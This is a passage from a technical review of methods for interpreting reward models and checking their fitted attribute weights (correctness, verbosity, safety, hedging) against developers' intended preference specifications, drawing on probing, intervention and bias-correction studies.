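| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorize nearly any assignment of labels to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably make such networks more selective.

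Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent an attribute better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

A control task for reward models needs a different shortcut, because an attribute such as harmlessness describes a whole response rather than a single word. Giving each response a random label would not help much, because good and bad probes alike would score at chance on held-out responses. The most likely shortcut is the subject of the prompt. Dangerous prompts more often lead to harmful responses, so a probe could predict harmfulness from the prompt alone.

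*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed, and transplants from early in the chain succeed more often. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting the state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between a state and its label. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another.

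An analyst of reward models could do the same by shuffling attribute labels among responses to the same prompt. A probe that uses only information about the prompt would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. Doing better on the real labels would show that the probe distinguishes responses to the same prompt, which is what matters for reinforcement learning.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task with random labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the hidden states contain nothing useful for the control task. Hidden states identify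 words, and a reward model's hidden states probably identify the prompt. High control accuracy may therefore reflect the information in the hidden state as well as the probe's capacity to memorize.

### Whether a straight-line response is evidence of use

Even a selective probe does not show that the reward head uses the attribute. *reward-lens* therefore compared concept directions with the head. It built directions for six concepts from contrasting examples, then changed the hidden state h to h + αv, where v is the concept direction, and recorded the score for α from −2 to 2. The slope of this dose–response curve is the change in reward for each unit added along the concept direction.

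| Concept | Skywork: alignment | Skywork: slope | Slope divided by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

For Skywork, the curves were almost perfectly straight. The paper calls this a strong signal that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

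At the final layer, however, a straight line is inevitable. Nothing but the head follows, so

r(h + αv) − r(h) = α (w · v) = α × ‖w‖ × alignment.

If the experiment intervened at the final layer, any direction, even a random one, would produce a straight line with a slope equal to its alignment multiplied by ‖w‖. The ratio of slope to alignment, shown in the last column of the table, is indeed nearly constant, ranging from 2.82 to 2.95. The rescaling before the head could account for the small differences. This suggests that the experiment did intervene at the final layer, which is the library's default. If so, the test confirms only that the head is linear and provides no information beyond the alignments.

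For ArmoRM, the slopes were about a hundredth as large or less, ranging from −0.003 to 0.008, and the ratio of slope to alignment varied from about 0.05 to 0.10. This variation is unsurprising because *reward-lens* calculated alignment with the plain average of ArmoRM's output directions, not the prompt-dependent combination that produces the score. The small slopes also reflect ArmoRM's much narrower range of scores.

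The alignments themselves contain less information than they seem to. Substituting the definition of the concept direction gives

w · v = (average of r⁺ − r⁻) / ‖average of (h⁺ − h⁻)‖,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the paired examples. Apart from the rescaling before the head, the slope is simply the average difference in score between the examples with and without the concept, divided by the distance between their average hidden states. An analyst could obtain the numerator without looking inside the model. If the examples differ in something besides the intended attribute, the alignment has the same error as a naive comparison of scores.

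Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both align positively with the head in Skywork (0.261 and 0.245) and in ArmoRM (0.062 and 0.080), which is a sign of such an error. One explanation is that the positive examples for both concepts share another quality, such as being more detailed. The agreement result is uncertain for a similar reason. In a separate test, Skywork scored flattering agreement with a false claim lower than an honest correction. *reward-lens* suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalizes flattery, although that test used only two pairs of responses.

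Chance alone would not produce these alignments. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the head and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so 0.340 is more than 20 standard deviations above zero. But differences between real responses are not random directions, so a better comparison would use contrasting examples for an attribute that should not matter, such as the name of a character in a story.

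A dose–response test can provide more evidence at an earlier layer, where the remaining layers can amplify, cancel or reverse the change. A consistent effect there, larger than that of control directions of the same length, would suggest that the model uses something along the concept direction. Removing the direction is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test necessity. Several directions may carry the same attribute, so the analyst should train a new probe after the removal to check whether the attribute is still readable.

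### Contributions of layers and their causal effects

Because the head is linear, the score can also be split exactly among the parts of the network that add to the hidden state. Skywork and ArmoRM each have 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's information separately. The final hidden state is the initial representation of the text plus what these 64 parts add. Multiplying each addition by w gives its direct contribution to the score.

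*reward-lens* tested whether these direct contributions predict causal importance. For a pair of responses, the library replaces one part's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change in score. The parts with the largest contributions did not produce the largest changes. Across three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, the rank correlation between contribution size and change size averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

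In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the feed-forward parts of the last three layers had the largest direct contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. The largest causal effects came from the feed-forward parts of the first two layers, at 30.3 and 11.5 points, and the attention part of the first layer, at 6.1. Direct contributions exclude a part's effects through later layers, so an early layer may contribute almost nothing directly to the score even though every later layer depends on its output.

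The causal figures also have a problem, because copying an early layer's output from one response to the other gives the later layers a mixture of two different texts. The resulting hidden states may never occur in normal use, as *reward-lens* acknowledges. The 30.3-point effect is several times the average gap of 6.4 points between responses in the helpfulness pairs. With only one pair per category, the exact correlations are also unreliable. The finding still supports the narrower conclusion that a large direct contribution is not enough to identify a part of the network as the cause of a preference. Similarly, an exact split along concept directions shows what the head adds up, but not which features of the text or which earlier computations produced it.

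### Completeness

Probes test attributes one at a time, so a long list of accurate probes could still miss most of what determines the score. Completeness measures whether the concepts together contain enough information to reproduce the model's output.

The model completeness error of Kůr and colleagues allows any function of the concept values to predict the output. For their stricter measure, the fidelity error, the analyst rebuilds the hidden state from the concept values, feeds it to the original head and compares the result with the original output. For a linear head, the errors satisfy

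model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ ‖w‖ × reconstruction error,

where reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original and rebuilt hidden states.

In the earlier example, concepts A and B rebuild (2, 1, 3) as (2, 0, 3). The score falls from 2.5 to 2, an error of 0.5. If the missing second number were always half of the first, a new function could recover it from A, and the model completeness error would be zero. Concept A alone rebuilds the hidden state as (2, 0, 0), which is more than three times as far from the original, but the score is still 2 because the head gives B no weight.

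A poor reconstruction can therefore still reproduce the score well. In tests on an image classifier, Kůr and colleagues found that the fidelity error just before the final layer was about a quarter of the upper limit. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output.

A set of concepts explains the reward scores only if the set is complete and each concept measures the attribute it is named after. The second condition cannot be checked mathematically. For example, a single direction parallel to w is complete because it reproduces every score exactly, but calling it "quality" would not explain the scores.

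The two requirements can conflict when the concepts come from probes. A reward score is a linear function of the hidden state and usually correlates with helpfulness, so a helpfulness probe can become more accurate by partly copying the reward head. Its readings will then explain the score better than human helpfulness ratings do, because they contain some of the score. They could also explain it better because they are less noisy than human ratings, so a high completeness figure is ambiguous. To avoid the copying, an analyst can train the probes on hidden states from a separate language model that has had no reward training. The analyst can then compare the share of within-prompt variance that these readings explain on held-out prompts with the share that human ratings explain.

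## Comparing fitted weights with the intended preferences

Once the attribute weights pass the tests above, the developer can compare them with the intended preference specification, a statement of which attributes should raise or lower the reward and by how much relative to one another. The weights match the specification if each has the intended sign, the attributes come in the intended order of importance and trade off at the intended ratio, and the weights vary with the prompt as intended. A reward model can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

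### Sign, order and trade-off ratio

The size of a single weight can't be compared with a specification because the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten makes every weight ten times larger but doesn't change any ranking. Reinforcement learning also gives the same result if the developer multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model by ten. In their HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean from the reward and divided it by its standard deviation before training a policy, which removed the original scale. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of two weights, so the developer can compare ratios with the specification instead.

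Suppose the fitted weights are 0.5 per rating point for correctness and 0.1 for verbosity. Five points of verbosity then raise the reward score as much as one point of correctness (0.5/0.1 = 5). If the specification ranks correctness first and penalizes verbosity, this model passes the order check but fails the sign check because its verbosity weight is positive.

The harm from such a failure depends on how much the attribute can vary. On a rating scale from 0 to 4, two responses can differ by at most four points of verbosity, enough to offset a loss of 0.8 points of correctness. If verbosity is instead measured in hundreds of words, it has no such limit, and a policy could offset a one-point loss of correctness by writing 500 more words.

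Checking whether the fitted weights follow the intended order of priority requires comparable units. Standardized weights rank attributes by how much a typical difference in the sample affects the score, whereas a rule such as "correctness before formatting" is about which attribute should take priority when the two conflict in a particular pair of responses. Raw weights match that rule more closely when the attributes are rated on the same scale.

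Ratios are also less certain than the weights they come from. If the standard errors in the example are 0.05 for correctness and 0.04 for verbosity, and the two errors are independent, the ratio of verbosity to correctness is 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.08. It would then be clear that the model rewards verbosity, but the exchange rate could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.36. Dividing by a large, precisely estimated weight reduces this uncertainty. Errors in the attribute labels are a separate problem because they shift weight between attributes, which changes the ratio itself.

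Some intended preferences are for a moderate amount of an attribute, so their weights have no single sign. Wang and colleagues also trained assistants with SteerLM, a method in which the developer requests a response with particular attribute ratings. They requested the maximum of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but 2 for complexity and verbosity, because they found that this gave better responses than requesting 4 for everything. To check such a preference, an analyst can fit one weight below the target, which should be positive, and another above it, which should be negative. A single weight fitted to the whole range could be close to zero even if the reward model scores responses exactly as the developer intends.

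### Weights that should depend on the prompt

Averaging over prompts can hide correct behaviour in the same way. Suppose a reward model gives safety a weight of 2.0 on the 10% of prompts that are harmful and −0.1 on the rest. If safety varies equally among the responses to both kinds of prompt, a regression with prompt baselines gives a pooled weight of

0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.11.

The model strongly rewards safety on prompts where safety matters, although its pooled weight of 0.11 looks like near-indifference. The small negative weight on harmless prompts may also be intended, since the "safer" of two answers to an innocent question is often the more evasive one. A model with a weight of 0.11 on every prompt would have the same pooled weight but would protect users far less.

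In general, with safety as the only attribute, the pooled weight is

w = Σ p_g v_g w_g / Σ p_g v_g,

where p_g is the share of responses in prompt group g, v_g is the within-prompt variance of safety in that group, and w_g is the group's weight. If the variance were four times as large on harmful prompts, the pooled weight would be (0.8 − 0.09)/1.3, or about 0.55, for the same reward model. A pooled weight can therefore rise or fall because the developer changed the mix of prompts.

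The remedy is to fit separate weights for each kind of prompt that the specification distinguishes. The analyst can then include as many harmful prompts as a precise estimate requires, whatever their share in real use. The grouping should depend only on the prompt, because sorting prompts by whether the responses were harmful would make the groups depend partly on the attribute under study.

### What published specifications contain

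Few specifications state a ratio. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave to the annotators who compared responses for *HelpSteer2-Preference* are a fairly detailed public specification. They rank four priorities from highest to lowest: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When these conflict, annotators should favour the higher one. Unnecessary verbosity counts against a response, and the shorter answer wins if two are otherwise tied. If a question has no definite answer, a response that expresses uncertainty should win.

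These rules determine the signs of the weights and their order by size, and they make one preference depend on the prompt, but they do not determine the ratios between the weights. Under a strict reading of the rules, no improvement in formatting could make up for a loss of correctness. A weighted sum of four attributes, each rated in whole points from 0 to 4, can meet that requirement only if each weight is more than four times the sum of all the lower ones, as with 1, 5, 25 and 125. But the instructions for grading the strength of a preference are more lenient. Annotators should choose "much better" if only one answer is correct, and also if there are major differences in readability and formatting. That would make a large difference in formatting count as much as a difference in correctness.

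Nvidia has published weights that look like an exception. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 have five outputs, one per attribute, so anyone who wants a single score has to combine them. Nvidia recommends a set of weights for doing so in the model card for *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*. The HelpSteer2 paper gives the same set, another for a model with 70 billion parameters, and a simpler "goodness score" that the team used when training assistants with the smaller model.

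| Attribute | 340B model | 70B model | 70B model, goodness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | not used |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | not used |

Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, rather than deciding what the models ought to reward. They then reported the models' accuracy on the same benchmark. They chose the goodness score because it best separated preferred from rejected responses to the benchmark's prompts. The weights therefore describe the preferences in RewardBench as reflected in these models' outputs.

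The 340B weights are still useful for trying out the checks. They match the annotation guidelines in the sign for verbosity and in placing correctness above coherence, the nearest counterpart to clarity. But their ratio does not fit a strict reading of the guidelines' priorities, because a two-point gain in coherence adds 0.92 to the score, while one point of correctness adds only 0.74. A less correct response would usually lose points for helpfulness as well, though.

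The two models also show that the ratio of two weights is unreliable when the attributes are correlated. Helpfulness has 0.41 times the weight of correctness in the larger model and 0.81 times in the smaller one. People's ratings of the two attributes are so highly correlated that moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking of responses, so a search for the best ranking does not determine how the weight is split. The difference between the models therefore does not show that Nvidia wanted helpfulness to count twice as much, relative to correctness, in the smaller one.

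### Three places where a mismatch can arise

Between a specification and a reward model there are three steps, and the intended preferences can change at each.

The first step is from the specification to the annotators, who may misread the guidelines, disagree with them or never see them. LMArena users, for instance, vote against refusals without following any developer's refusal policy.

When language models do the labelling, the written criteria seem to matter more than the choice of judge. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had models grade reports on the security of invented cloud-computing accounts. A report passed only if it met every item on a checklist. With the researchers' own checklists, about 96% to 98% of the correct reports passed. With checklists written by a language model, 2% to 8% did, mostly because the items required things that weren't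 part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems. Changing the judge model changed these rates by only a few percentage points. A developer who dislikes an LLM judge's labels should therefore examine the criteria before looking for a better judge.

The second step is from the annotators' judgements to the dataset. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, because they might add noise to training. The rule in favour of the shorter answer should apply to close calls, so the exclusion may have removed some of the clearest evidence of that rule. Data collection can also leave out a preference altogether. HelpSteer2's annotators skipped tasks that required programming, so a model cannot learn directly from the data what its developers want from code.

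The third step is from the dataset to the reward model, which may learn the wrong rule from good examples or fail to learn a rare one. In SEAL, the weight on harmlessness changed from negative to positive after training on Anthropic's data, so the model learned the intended sign in that case.

An analyst can find where a mismatch arises by fitting the same attributes to the annotators' individual judgements, the released labels and the reward model's scores. Suppose the specification implies a ratio of −0.2 between the verbosity and correctness weights. If the judgements give −0.2, the labels −0.15 and the reward model +0.2, most of the change occurred in training. If the judgements already give +0.2, a better reward model would reproduce the mismatch more closely. Ratios also make logistic regressions on choices comparable with linear regressions on scores, because unexplained variation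 shrinks all the logistic coefficients by roughly the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

### Judges that agree on attributes but weigh them differently

A low weight on correctness can mean that a model detects errors but penalizes them too little, or that it fails to detect them. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations for LLM judges, which can answer separate questions about which response is more correct, clearer or better overall. It does not study scalar reward models, which cannot be asked about one attribute at a time.

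The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and had 21 model judges compare each pair overall and on 87 attributes. They ran each attribute comparison in both presentation orders, which took 182.7 million model calls. They fitted a logistic regression for each judge to predict its overall choices from its attribute comparisons.

Judges mostly agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed on the winner. Two judges' attribute comparisons matched 85.9% of the time when they chose different winners and 91.9% when they chose the same one. These figures exclude two judges with a severe position bias and count only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Requiring consistent answers drops the difficult cases, so agreement on all comparisons would probably be lower. Agreement also varied widely by attribute. When the winners differed,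 judges agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Many disputes about correctness may therefore come from disagreement about the facts.

Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs that the models had disagreed on. They agreed on 57.6% of the overall choices and 92.8% of the attribute comparisons. The researchers selected the pairs and the two or three attributes for each, so this shows that the pattern can occur among people but not how common it is.

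The weights differed between judges by much more than chance would produce. When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights on separate halves of the data, the two sets agreed closely, with a corrected reliability of 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609, whereas two judges with the same underlying weights would have shown a correlation above 0.9. Differences in how the judges read the attributes do not explain this gap, because the correlation was still only 0.575 when every judge's regression used the same attribute comparisons.

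The order of the weights clearly differs between some judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, which agrees with the guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, which the guidelines do not support. However, because the 87 attributes overlap, a judge's preference for correct responses may be spread over several of them, including factual accuracy and the correctness of the final answer. Comparing only one of these weights with the weights of other attributes could understate that preference.

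#### Changing the weights directly

Cao and colleagues next kept each judge's attribute comparisons but replaced its weights with ones fitted to the reference labels in each source, which are human preferences, preferences from other models or a benchmark's answers. On held-out pairs, average agreement with these labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain comes from one benchmark in which style reveals the answer, and without it the average improvement was 3.99 points.

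The researchers compared this reweighting with fine-tuning on four of the judges. With 256 labels per source, reweighting gave higher agreement for all four. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed attribute comparisons and a single set of weights per source evidently miss something that fine-tuning can learn from more data.

They also tried the more usual approach of writing the criteria into the judge's instructions, naming the six attributes with the largest target weights for each source. The table compares the judges on accuracy (agreement with the reference labels) and on the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between each judge's 87 weights and the target weights.

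| Judge | Accuracy without criteria | Accuracy with criteria | Similarity without criteria | Similarity with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.9 | 71.9 |

The written criteria made all four judges more accurate, but they moved the smallest judge's weights further from the target. A model that agrees more often with the desired choices may therefore not be making them for the desired reasons. The original attribute comparisons also predicted the new choices less well for every judge.

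Distance from the target weights is an imperfect measure because a few attributes can stand in for many correlated ones and produce nearly the same choices. When the researchers fitted weights for only the same six attributes, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose to 68.6%, but the similarity was 57.3, slightly below that of the unmodified judge. Developers comparing long lists of weights should first merge attributes that measure almost the same thing.

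The targets in this study are fitted to labels, so any faults in the labels carry over to the targets. The targets also conflict between datasets. Verbosity was associated with the preferred response in Nectar and with the rejected response in PPE Best-of-K, so no single set of weights could match both.

### Departures from intent in current reward models

For scalar reward models, tests of single attributes provide the clearest evidence of mismatch. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three recent Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older OpenAssistant model. They report that biases involving length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and overconfidence persist in high-quality models. They also found that the models score text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles the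 style of particular language models, a preference developers are unlikely to have specified.

To test the effect of length, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer to grade-school mathematics problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words and the wordy correct ones 477. The length of a correct answer should not affect how often a reward model prefers it to an incorrect one. The OpenAssistant model showed the familiar bias towards length, preferring the correct answer far more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one.

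This is a failure in the ratio between the verbosity penalty and the correctness reward. Penalizing verbosity is consistent with many specifications, but it becomes a fault when 293 extra words lower the score by more than being correct raises it. Someone who checked only the sign of the verbosity weight would conclude that these newer models were fixed.

The overconfidence results concern an attribute whose intended weight depends on the response. The researchers added a phrase to some answers stating that the writer was not entirely sure. Hedging should cost a correct answer something and should help an incorrect one, so the intended order of the rewards is

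correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ incorrect and hedged ≥ incorrect and direct.

All five models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A regression would need an interaction term between hedging and correctness to detect this problem reliably.

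### Correcting one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining the models. They built a concept direction p of length 1 for each bias from contrasting examples and subtracted the corresponding part of the last hidden state:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p,

with α = 1 in most experiments. With α = 1, this removes the direction's whole contribution to the score, (p · h)(w · p), where w is the reward head. The correction therefore makes the model neutral along the direction. It does not set the weight to whatever value the specification requires.

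The method reduced biases related to length, hedging and position without significantly lowering the models' accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. After the correction for hedging, each model still preferred direct answers where it had ranked the correct answer first, and preferred hedged answers where it had not. The researchers report that the method worked poorly on sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style. They suggest that such biases depend on context in ways that a single direction cannot represent.

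Removing one bias may strengthen another. Fein and colleagues, citing earlier work by Lamparth and others, argue that unwanted features in preference data correlate with quality and with each other, so a correction aimed at one of them tends to redirect the bias. The omitted-variable formula shows how this could happen in training. Suppose that length has a standardized weight of 0.3 in the preference data, the use of lists has a weight of 0.1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. If a developer prevents the reward model from using length but trains it on the same labels, the best-fitting weight for lists becomes

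0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The length check now comes out clean, and the model rewards lists two and a half times as much as before.

Subtracting a direction p also changes the weight of any concept whose direction q overlaps with p, from w · q to w · q − (w · p)(p · q). If both weights are 0.3 and the cosine between p and q is 0.5, removing the first weight halves the second to 0.15. If the second concept is helpfulness, the correction has weakened a preference that the developer wanted to keep. The overlaps were even larger in the Skywork model that *reward-lens* examined. After any correction, the developer should refit all the weights and repeat the four checks for each.

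### Putting fitted weights into words

The people who decide what an assistant should value may not be able to judge a list of coefficients. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, developed a way to put fitted preferences into sentences that people can correct. A language model first proposes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. It condenses these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. The model then compares options on every dimension, and a regression finds each dimension's direction in a text embedding.

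After a person makes a choice, the system displays the inferred preferences on a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" through "indifferent" to "love". The person can confirm or remove each inference or, in another version, move it to a different level. The final fit combines the choices with a penalty for departing from the corrected profile. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the fit to the named dimensions improved predictions of held-out choices, and the corrections improved them further.

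Wojtowicz and colleagues modelled individual people's preferences, and their method would need one change to work on a reward model. When a person corrects a description of their own preferences, the correction is evidence about that person and should influence the fit. But a developer who edits the description of a reward model does not change the model's weights, so the edited version is better treated as a draft of the specification, in which each edit marks a mismatch to investigate.

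Words such as "like" and "love" indicate whether an attribute should raise or lower the score and roughly how attributes rank, but not how much more one should count than another. To check the trade-offs, the analyst could show the developers pairs of responses that the reward model scores equally, such as a short answer with one minor error and a much longer correct answer. If the developers consistently prefer one, the model's relative weights are wrong, and their preference shows which attribute should count for more.

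The named dimensions may also miss much of what distinguishes responses. For language-model responses, 15 dimensions captured about 6% of the variance in the embedding differences between options, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Many of those differences may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, so the 6% figure does not measure how much of a reward score the dimensions would explain. Still, someone who approves a summary based on these dimensions is approving only the properties it names.

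### When the specification or the labels are at fault

The comparison so far treats the specification as the standard, but the specification may itself be wrong. Developers write specifications in advance and in general terms, while annotators respond to actual text, so a reward model that departs from the written rules may have learned something sensible that they omit. The attribute labels may also be wrong, which could make a model that matches the specification appear to depart from it.

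Asgari and colleagues give an example of a faulty specification using RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked whether responses were faithful to their source texts. A language model wrote ten reasonable-sounding checks for faithfulness. Only 41% of the responses that people had accepted as faithful passed all ten, whereas 81% passed when the judge gave an overall verdict. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed one check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. Answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference, which the annotators had allowed. A reward model trained on their judgements would have correctly accepted such inferences, in violation of the written rule.

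The objection is sound, but the comparison is still useful. A mismatch shows that at least one of the specification, the attribute labels and the reward model is wrong. To find out which, a developer can select pairs of responses that the specification and the reward model rank differently. People who understand the assistant's purpose then judge each pair without knowing which response the model scored higher, and someone else checks the attribute labels. If the labels are wrong, the weights need refitting. If the judges agree with the reward model, the specification needs revising, and if they agree with the specification, the problem is in the preference data or the training.

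Revising the specification merely to fit what a model already does is risky. Asgari and colleagues asked language models to review and improve checklists without labelled examples. When the models started from the researchers' own checklists, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% as the models added their own requirements. Across the revisions, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report. Checklists kept their quality much more often when the researchers tested each revision against labelled examples and protected the checks that had come from human labels. A developer who changes a specification after seeing a model's fitted weights can similarly keep a rule unless human judgements of particular responses count against it.
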